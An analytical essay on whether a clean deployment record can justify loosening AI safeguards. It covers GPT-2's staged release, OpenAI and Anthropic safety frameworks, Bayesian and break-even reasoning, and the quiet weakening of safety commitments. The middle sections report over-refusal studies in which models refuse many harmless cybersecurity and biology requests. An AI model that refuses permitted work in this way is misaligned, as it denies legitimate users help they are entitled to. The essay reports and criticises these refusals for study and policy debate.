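# Whether benign deployment experience can justify loosening AI safeguards

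## What loosening means and what counts as benign experience

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use of an AI model. Developers must choose safeguards before they know how people will use a model, so some turn out stricter than necessary and others too weak. If a developer sees none of the misuse it feared after months of use, it may want to relax a safeguard and cite that experience as the reason. An early, well-documented case is OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and its 2019 language model GPT-2.

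### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more. It published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It also said it was unsure that withholding the model was right, and it expected that some other researchers could rebuild it.

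OpenAI then released the model in stages: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Solaiman, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), describes the period between such stages as time to watch for malicious actors and study possible harms. OpenAI used this time to look for discussion of misuse, code or documentation that would support it, and actual cases. It could not observe use directly, because people ran the downloaded weights on their own machines. It also gave the larger versions to research partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect the model's output.

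Some of the early results were reasons for caution. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Detectors had accuracy rates in the low to mid 90s, but a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. OpenAI still planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan.

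OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). It wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or cases. OpenAI also gave other reasons for the release: readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public; other groups had released larger models since August; and it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, had told MIT Technology Review that AI lacked historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, so OpenAI was generating its own evidence.

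By August, release was already the default unless bad news emerged, so the months without misuse removed an obstacle but gave OpenAI little positive reason to release. OpenAI's experience in those months was also with the smaller versions, because it had shared the full model only with partners. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and it thought misuse would become more likely as the output of text generators became more reliable.

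### Safeguards, thresholds and risk categories

Withholding a model is about the bluntest safeguard. Companies that serve a model through their own website or programming interface have finer ones. They write usage policies that forbid certain uses, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that flag or block risky requests and answers. They also review logged conversations, close accounts, and reserve some abilities for customers they have vetted. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing its most severe risks, sorts such measures by what the developer has to show: that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not attempt misuse. Experience bears on these claims differently. A year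 without incident among vetted biologists is evidence about how such users behave, but hardly any evidence about how well refusals hold up against a determined attacker.

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer says it must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two, "High" and "Critical." A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it could open a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws.

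Each threshold belongs to a risk category, a type of harm that a developer's safety framework commits it to track. OpenAI's 2025 framework has three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify as a category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

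### Five kinds of loosening

Loosening covers several acts that differ in what they change and when. The simplest is removing a safeguard, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-2's weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a written commitment in October 2024 to protect its less capable models against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. It did so on the grounds that those models had not reached a harmful level of capability.

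A developer can also keep a safeguard but narrow its scope. In May 2025 Anthropic changed the security standard for its more capable models so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Anthropic also narrowed the filters on Claude Fable 5, a change users could notice directly.

Raising a threshold delays when stronger safeguards become due. Anthropic's policy once required them for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not reached that level, but reported that confidently ruling it out was getting harder. Two weeks later, a rewritten policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

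Dropping a risk category goes further, because a developer that stops tracking a harm may also stop measuring it and so lose evidence it would later want. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy left out radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company gave no explanation, and guess that it may now consider a catastrophe involving these weapons unlikely.

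The mildest kind of loosening keeps the general rule but exempts vetted users from it. Since October 2024, Anthropic has allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the full set of safeguards for sufficiently trusted customers. Its current policy allows it to exempt them from the classifiers.

Removing a filter, narrowing it or admitting vetted users changes what people can do with a model the same day. Raising a threshold or dropping a risk category may have no effect until a more capable model arrives, perhaps a year later. Until the change has an effect, an uneventful record provides no evidence about whether it was wise.

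### The argument from a clean record

Deployment experience is what a developer learns from a model's real use: misuse it found, misuse it looked for and did not find, and complaints from people whom a safeguard blocked. It does not include laboratory results, such as those of Middlebury researchers who trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies to show what a misuser could do. A clean record is a period of deployment in which no serious misuse of the feared kind became known, though some may have gone undiscovered.

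Write H for the feared harm. The argument then runs as follows.

1. The developer feared H and put a safeguard in place against it.
2. Many people then used the model.
3. Nobody observed H.
4. So H is less likely than the developer thought.
5. So the developer may loosen the safeguard.

Wide use (step 2) matters only if some users had a motive and an opportunity to cause H. Ten million conversations about homework don't test whether a model helps to build weapons. Failing to observe H (step 3) matters only if somebody would probably have noticed H if it had occurred.

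Even if H did not happen, the conclusion that H is unlikely (step 4) does not follow if the safeguard prevented it. In that case, a developer that removed the safeguard because of the clean record would be removing the cause of that record. So it matters whether the safeguards produced the clean record. GPT-2 is an unusually simple case because OpenAI had no control over the smaller versions once it had published their weights, so its safeguards cannot explain why nobody was seen misusing those versions.

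The last step, permission to loosen, needs more than a lower estimate of H, because a harm can be less likely than feared and still too likely to accept. The estimate also has to hold for the model that will run under the looser rule, which is often stronger than the models that produced the record. OpenAI drew this line in a footnote to the 2025 framework, writing that past deployment is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized."

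Whether loosening is permissible also depends on how bad a mistake would be, and therefore on whether the developer could notice and undo it. If a developer can make a filter block less without missing more misuse, it can do so without deciding how likely H is, which avoids most of the argument.

### Grounds other than experience

Developers often have several reasons for relaxing a safeguard, and some of them are not evidence about H. User complaints are part of deployment experience and can justify a change, but they do so by showing how a safeguard burdens the people it wrongly blocks, not by providing evidence about H. Another reason is expense. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. A company could want to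 drop such a system just to save money. Developers may also face political pressure. A government may have good reasons for wanting models to refuse less, but its preference is not evidence about misuse.

Two leading companies have written competition into their policies. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if it did not. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic kept firm commitments to the measures it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, but turned the more demanding ones, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it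 argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so its argument rested on a forecast about rivals rather than on a clean record.

How much Anthropic loosened is open to dispute. Williams and Freund point out that it lowered none of its existing protections, and that a footnote in the older policy already contained an escape clause in case competitors did not keep up. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if others fell short. It now starts from a lower one that it will raise if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They still ended up with a fairly favourable view, largely because they prefer candour about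 constraints to a promise the company would not have kept. Anthropic's board and the trust that helps govern the company must also both approve the risk report when a decision to proceed relies heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks.

OpenAI's version is a clause in its 2025 framework. If another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, which is a fair summary but leaves out most of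 the conditions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite, so the clause may be changed or removed.

The reasoning in both policies runs opposite to the argument about GPT-2. A rival that releases a dangerous model without protections makes H more likely, but the developer loosens its own safeguard anyway because that safeguard now prevents a smaller share of the harm. One well-documented case of serious misuse would undercut the argument for loosening based on a clean record, but would leave the argument based on competition roughly unchanged. The competition argument depends on whether the rival really lacks comparable safeguards.

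## The case for letting field data count in both directions

Developers already tighten safeguards when they find serious misuse in field data. People who want a clean record to count as well argue that if an incident would raise a developer's estimate of the danger, a period without incidents must lower it.

### Why a quiet year is evidence

The argument starts from an ordinary definition of evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis, as Downey explains in *Absence of Evidence*, if it would be more likely were the hypothesis true than were it false. If it would be less likely, it counts against the hypothesis. Let H now stand for the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, meaning that people can and will use it to do the feared harm, and let E be the observation of such misuse during a year of deployment. Then:

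P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

P(H) is the developer's estimate today. P(H|E) is what the estimate should become if misuse appears over the next year, and P(H|not E) is what it should become if none does. The formula weights each by how likely that outcome is, so today's estimate is an average of the two and has to lie between them. If misuse would raise the estimate, a year without misuse has to lower it.

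Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The essay gives an example of breaking it: the claim that an absence of sabotage proved there was a secret network of Japanese-American saboteurs. Anyone who believed that would also have to count actual sabotage as evidence against the network. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats every incident as proof of danger and every quiet month as proof that misusers are hiding. They may be hiding, but that can at most make the quiet month uninformative.

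Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 0.20. A dangerous model has a 0.30 chance of showing misuse within a year, and any other model has a 0.02 chance, which allows for false alarms. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous. Misuse would appear in 60 of those and in 16 of the other 800, so an incident raises the estimate to 60/76, or about 0.79. Of the 924 models with no incident, 140 would be dangerous, so a year without one lowers the estimate to about 0.15.

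Both updates are correct, although the one from an incident is about twelve times as large as the one from a clean year. An incident is fifteen times as likely if the model is dangerous (0.30 against 0.02), while a clean year is only 1.4 times as likely if the model is safe (0.98 against 0.70). Incidents are also rarer than clean years, and the two updates cancel exactly when each is weighted by the probability of the outcome that causes it.

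If each clean year is a fresh and equally good test, two bring the estimate to about 0.11 and five to about 0.04. After an incident, it would take eight clean years to get back to 0.20. So a developer that reacts sharply to bad news and mildly to good news may be weighing the evidence correctly, though giving good news no weight would be a mistake.

The result depends heavily on the 0.30. If the developer had only a 0.05 chance of seeing misuse from a dangerous model, a clean year would lower the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.195. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, describes a common view that failing to find something is evidence of its absence only if one would strongly have expected to find it had it been there. Scientists who study the distant past often rely on absence without any such expectation, and Brewer defends them because the practice gives them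 related hypotheses to investigate. By that reasoning, a clean record under poor monitoring would still be useful as a reason to check the monitoring.

### What needless blocking costs

Whether 0.15 is low enough to justify loosening safeguards depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The harm from blocking too much is easy to overlook because the people affected don't appear in incident reports. Researchers measure it as over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses or its filters block.

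*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a national competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Mentioning authorisation seemed to make refusals more likely, as the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned it and 11.6% of those that did not. Attackers can use models without such safeguards, so the refusals mostly hinder defenders. But the three models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

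Over-refusal in biology persisted into 2026. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. Nineteen models refused 20.0% of the harmless versions on average, with a range of 0% to 91.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of them, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both models refused every task in the riskiest group, so the extra refusals prevented no additional misuse on this test, though they may have stopped kinds of misuse the test did not include. The researchers have an interest in the result because they work at a private company and had run into such refusals themselves, but they published their main prompts and code.

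Low refusal rates don't prove good judgement either. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered almost all the harmless requests, but in a separate test of plainly harmful ones, each refused only one attempt in 75. xAI's Grok 4.20 did much better, refusing 3.0% of the harmless tasks, 81.7% of the riskiest group and all 75 plainly harmful attempts. A biologist whom Opus 4.7 turns away can take the question to Mistral or DeepSeek, and so can someone with worse intentions. If many legitimate users switch, a strict safeguard moves them to products with weaker safeguards. Weidener and colleagues show that these alternatives exist, but they did not track whether users switched to them. Complaints about the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 suggest that users do notice such restrictions.

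The burden also varies with the work. In *SkillShield* (2026), a study of protections for coding assistants, five existing defences caused no safety refusals on 731 ordinary programming tasks. The study's own defence caused very few when its rules named specific dangerous commands. Rules distilled from past failures were broader, and in the worst case a model using them refused 16.3% of the tasks. This matters for loosening because a rule that a developer writes after an incident may well be broad too.

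A crude safeguard, even one only a sentence or two long, can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that adding an instruction that primed a model to refuse raised its refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 39%. But in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), the defence with the fewest needless refusals was also less effective at blocking unsafe prompts.

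### OpenAI's image policy of March 2025

OpenAI applied much of this reasoning when it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025. With its older DALL·E models, it had tried to block every image of a public figure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced that the new generator would depict adult public figures under the same rules as other real people, unless they opted out. The generator would also draw hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts.

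Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang wrote that the model used to refuse requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. OpenAI loosened several rules in the launch, but it kept protections for minors strict and added a refusal for images in the style of a living artist.

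Most of Jang's essay concerns what is lost when a company says no. Broad restrictions "always feel safest", but people at a company rarely count the good things a rule prevented. Some call these losses "invisible graveyards", which Jang finds a bit too morbid. Jang describes colleagues asking whether ChatGPT really needed better memes when people could use the same memes to hurt others. Jang thinks the question itself is unfair, because it requires small everyday benefits to be justified against a hypothetical worst case.

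The essay draws on earlier launches as evidence about benefits. Jang writes that OpenAI's staff kept discovering uses they had never imagined, but gives no figures for misuse of DALL·E or of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. DALL·E's record could not have settled much about images of public figures anyway, because OpenAI had tried to stop people from making them at all. Jang also credits more precise technical tools. The decision looks to me like a bet on benefits and better tools, with a promise to adjust the policy after launch, and it seems to have relied little on a clean record.

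The system card does contain measurements of over-refusal. OpenAI tested the generator first with filters alone, then with the chat model also able to refuse a request before any image was made.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, filters and refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
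| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe output and more than doubled the needless refusals. On prompts that resembled real use, it changed little, and the rate of needless refusals stayed below 1%. Tests that concentrate on borderline requests are therefore useful for finding where a safeguard goes wrong, but they exaggerate how often an ordinary user will encounter those errors. The same caution applies to the biology figures.

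Simon Willison, an independent developer, noticed the new rule on public figures at once and, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, called it much more permissive than DALL·E's (Willison, 2025). Commenting on Jang's essay two days after the launch, Willison (2025) recalled that when only OpenAI had models worth using, it felt as though San Francisco's values were being pushed on the entire world. Willison shares many of those values and still found the change reassuring. This is one person's reaction, but it shows how a restriction can reduce trust in an AI company even among people it never blocks.

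### Learning by deploying

Jang presents later policy changes as the point of iterative deployment, OpenAI's doctrine of releasing models in steps and learning from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the doctrine by contrasting two pictures of progress. If powerful AI arrived in a single jump, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI now says it did with GPT-2. If AI instead improves in steps, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

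Some good evidence supports the doctrine. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the company's first two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of actors who misused the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

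OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study of longer text, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and it came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. It ended its waiting list for access after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

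Deployment thus gave OpenAI reasons to tighten some measures and to doubt others. Although its record was far from clean, it had grounds for loosening because it had tested what happened when customers could generate longer text, and it believed that better detection could partly replace the waiting list. Both are more direct reasons to relax a safeguard than a year in which no problems were discovered.

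OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long unattended tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited use. The first version of the new safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI went on adjusting them to interrupt people less often without weakening the protection.

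This works only if early failures are visible and small enough to survive. OpenAI itself accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### Resilience over restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

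Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. Someone planning a phishing attack and someone in marketing may both ask a model for a persuasive email, and nothing in the request distinguishes them. A model strict enough to refuse the attacker will also refuse the marketer, and the attacker can still split the job into innocent-looking pieces. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the target whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main checks on purchases of materials and equipment. They add that defenders also need capable AI, and lose it if models refuse to help find security flaws.

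They call the general strategy resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think nonproliferation is unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. They also think it makes society fragile, because everything then depends on a few companies' controls never failing.

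If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, loosening a model's safeguards removes little protection, whether or not the model has a clean record, because those safeguards were never the main protection. They would also reject the 0.20 in the worked example, because they hold that nobody has a sound basis for putting numbers on AI risk. The probability rule survives this objection in a weaker form, since good news must still count for something even if nobody can say how much. But a developer could no longer calculate when it had seen enough good news to loosen the safeguards.

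The argument is most convincing for phishing, where the outside defences have had decades to improve. It is weaker where such defences are thin or where one failure could kill thousands of people. On cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI is counterproductive unless the balance shifts from defenders to attackers. They wrote that more than a year before OpenAI rated a model Critical for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws. Such a model could help either side, so whether the balance has shifted now needs checking. They also concede that some resilience measures, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

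### Who reads the data

A developer that judges its own record also has a commercial interest in judging it favourably. Fewer refusals make a product more attractive, and the company holds the logs that would show whether loosening was a mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* put the 2025 change in the context of competition from xAI's Grok 3, which had almost no restrictions on images, and political pressure on AI companies in the United States to be "less woke". Jang's essay mentions neither. The omission doesn't make its stated reasons insincere, but readers can't tell from the essay how much competition and political pressure mattered.

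Defenders of loosening can reply that incentives also push companies toward too much caution. A harmful image can become a news story that names the company, but no story appears when thousands of people give up on reasonable requests. Jang admits that broad restrictions are also the easiest choice. An employee who approves a risky change can expect blame if it goes wrong and will seldom get credit for the work it made possible. A company may therefore keep a useless safeguard for years because no one inside has a reason to question it.

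Commercial pressure and fear of blame don't necessarily cancel out. Commercial pressure is probably stronger for a popular feature and fear of blame stronger for anything related to weapons, so a company could be too loose in one area and too strict in another. That is a reason for outsiders to check for both kinds of error. They can already check for excessive strictness, since Weidener and colleagues needed only ordinary access to the models to count needless refusals. Misuse is harder to measure from outside because developers hold most of the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor write that strikingly little is known about how malicious actors actually use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports. Their proposed remedies include mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent researchers.

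## The case for making safeguards harder to loosen than to tighten

When a developer profits from loosening safeguards and also judges its own record, outsiders have a reason to want a ratchet, a rule that makes safeguards harder to loosen than to tighten. Defenders of a ratchet can accept that a year without known incidents makes it less likely that a model is dangerous, but they dispute how much a developer may loosen safeguards on that evidence.

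### Belief and the bar for acting

A developer that refuses to lower its estimate of the danger, whatever happens, breaks the rule that Yudkowsky named. A developer that lowers its estimate exactly as the evidence requires, but demands more evidence before loosening safeguards than before tightening them, breaks no rule of probability. People often confuse the two. How sure people need to be depends on what happens if they are wrong. To adapt an example from Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), being 95% sure that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus may be enough for injecting mice but is nowhere near enough for injecting children.

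### The break-even rule

Let p be the estimated probability that the feared harm happens if the developer drops the safeguard. Let H now stand for the size of that harm, and C for the cost of the safeguard over the same period, in the same units. C includes blocked work and lost customers as well as computing. Keeping the safeguard costs C, and dropping it costs p × H on average, so the developer should keep it as long as

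p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

C/H is the break-even probability. Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

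The developer whose estimate fell from 0.20 to 0.15 after one clean year can justify loosening if H is six times C, because the break-even probability is then 1/6, or about 0.167. If H is a thousand times C, the break-even probability is 0.001, and one clean year is not enough. The developer would need seventeen clean years in all, assuming each further year is an equally good test. OpenAI's rule on pictures of public figures was probably closer to the sixfold case, and a filter against biological weapons is probably closer to the thousandfold case.

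The rule uses the same threshold, C/H, for loosening and tightening, even though it looks like a ratchet when H is large. Suppose the estimate is 0.0005, below a break-even of 0.001, so the developer has no safeguard. With the same figures for how often dangerous and harmless models show misuse, a single incident raises the estimate to about 0.0075, and the developer should add a safeguard. It then takes six years without an incident to bring the estimate back under 0.001. The developer therefore tightens immediately after an incident but loosens only after six years, while applying the same threshold throughout. To justify using different thresholds, a defender of the ratchet has to identify something that differs between loosening and tightening.

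The calculation also assumes that the safeguard prevents the harm completely. If it removes only a fraction e of the expected harm, the developer should keep it while e × p × H > C, and the break-even value of p rises to C/(e × H). With H at six times C, a filter that stops half the harm has a break-even of 0.33, so it was not worth keeping even before the clean year, when p was 0.20. A much less effective filter can still be worth keeping if the harm is large enough. With H at a thousand times C, a filter that stops only one hundredth of the harm has a break-even of 0.1, so it is still worth keeping when p is 0.15.

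Where safeguards overlap, each one's e should count only what it adds to the others. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor think e is small for most model-level safeguards, and the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses about less careful rivals are based on the assumption that a rival's release can reduce e.

### Steps that cannot be taken back

A developer can usually remove a safeguard that it added too hastily, but it can't always restore one that it has removed. The clearest example is publishing a model's weights, which nobody can then recall.

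In the earlier case, H is six times C, both counted per year, and the estimate is 0.15. Suppose the model will be in use for two more years, and a study due in one year will show for certain whether it is dangerous. Loosening saves C a year but has an expected loss of 0.15 × 6C, or 0.9C, so it gains 0.1C a year on average. A developer that has seen the study will loosen only if the model is safe, which gives it an 85% chance of saving C in the second year.

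| Choice | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen now with no way back | 0.10C | 0.10C | 0.20C |
| Keep the safeguard until the study arrives, then decide | 0 | 0.85C | 0.85C |
| Loosen now, restore the safeguard if the study finds danger | 0.10C | 0.85C | 0.95C |

With the same beliefs and stakes, the developer should loosen at once if it can reverse the step, and wait if it can't. Loosening irreversibly would beat waiting only if the estimate were below 1/11, or about 0.09, instead of 0.167, which takes three clean years rather than one.

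Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced this idea in 1974, in work on whether to develop wild land when its value is still unknown. They called the benefit of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

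Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short derivation. Applied to a safeguard, it comes to

value of waiting = E[max(keep, loosen)] − max(E[keep], E[loosen]),

where E means the average over what the developer might learn, and "keep" and "loosen" are the payoffs in the second year. The developer gets the left-hand term if it learns first and then picks the better option. It gets the right-hand term if it has to pick on present knowledge. Learning first can never do worse on average, so the value is zero or more. In the example it is 0.85C − 0.10C, or 0.75C. Fisher shows that an investor's option to postpone building a factory has the same mathematical form.

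An irreversible step can still be justified if the benefit of acting now outweighs the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken", a line that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. The longer no disaster occurs, the lower the estimated chance of one. Yet adoption should stay slow for a long time and speed up only when society is fairly certain that no disaster is coming, because some sectors will be unable to switch back. The expected loss from adopting is proportional to the probability that a sector gets stuck. If that probability were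 zero, each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, once damages are large, society should generally adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. The technology's potential for damage grows with its abilities, and a short delay sacrifices little of a benefit that keeps growing. But their result assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

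That assumption matters because, as Fisher and Hanemann accept, the case for taking part of a step gets stronger if people can learn about the step only by taking it. An oil company, for example, drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann think this kind of learning is often more relevant.

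*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a model in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with the amount of use. In this model, if adoption is reversible, a regulator should allow full adoption even when it expects a modest loss at first, because the value of what it learns outweighs that loss. Only a very pessimistic regulator should refuse. If adoption is irreversible, the regulator should be somewhat more cautious, and for a range of beliefs the best choice is partial adoption.

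Safeguards involve both kinds of learning. A developer can hire testers to attack a model, or run a trial of how much it helps a novice, while keeping every filter on. It can't find out what real misusers would do without a filter unless it removes that filter for some users, though it may not have to remove it for everyone. The value of waiting therefore supports small, reversible trials and counts most heavily against a single large, irreversible step.

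Economists disagree about how much the value of waiting matters in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the preference for waiting holds more widely than previously recognised, though it can fail when people are unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which the effect existed but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. For AI, this would mean that a developer's estimates of H and C often matter more than the value of waiting.

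### Promises and small steps

Two further arguments for a ratchet concern how companies behave. They apply even to steps that a developer could reverse.

A safety commitment is useful to outsiders because the company is supposed to keep it even when it becomes burdensome. If the company may drop the commitment in response to favorable evidence, and also decides what counts as favorable, it has the most reason to find such evidence when the commitment becomes burdensome. Outsiders then learn little from the commitment beyond what the company currently intends.

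Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's rewritten policy. Many people who worried about AI had treated the old policy as a compromise in which development could continue for now because it would be stopped later if the stated conditions weren't met. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Habryka also objects to trying out which firm commitments work best, since a company that is still experimenting with a commitment hasn't made a firm one.

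Yet neither critic wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the policy unworkable, and Mowshowitz would rather the company drop a commitment openly than break it quietly. They want the company to lose trust for the change. That is a weaker demand than a ban on loosening, and probably a more realistic one. Anthropic justified the change by pointing to its rivals rather than to a clean record, but the worry about promises is the same in both cases. A company could address much of that worry by writing down in advance what evidence would release it from the commitment. Favorable evidence could then justify loosening, but the promise would still constrain the company, which could not choose the test after seeing the result.

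Loosening a safeguard in small steps can also add up to a large increase in risk that nobody decided to accept. If a developer relaxes a safeguard ten times and each change raises the risk by a tenth, each looks minor compared with the previous version, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. This kind of drift is a common explanation for the Space Shuttle disasters.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven AI developers' written safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each company's own account of the revision mentioned the changes. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Where a company had published an account, 70% of the weakenings could not be fully identified from it, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

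Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It now refers only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced its promise to continue enabling outside research and government access with a narrower, discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

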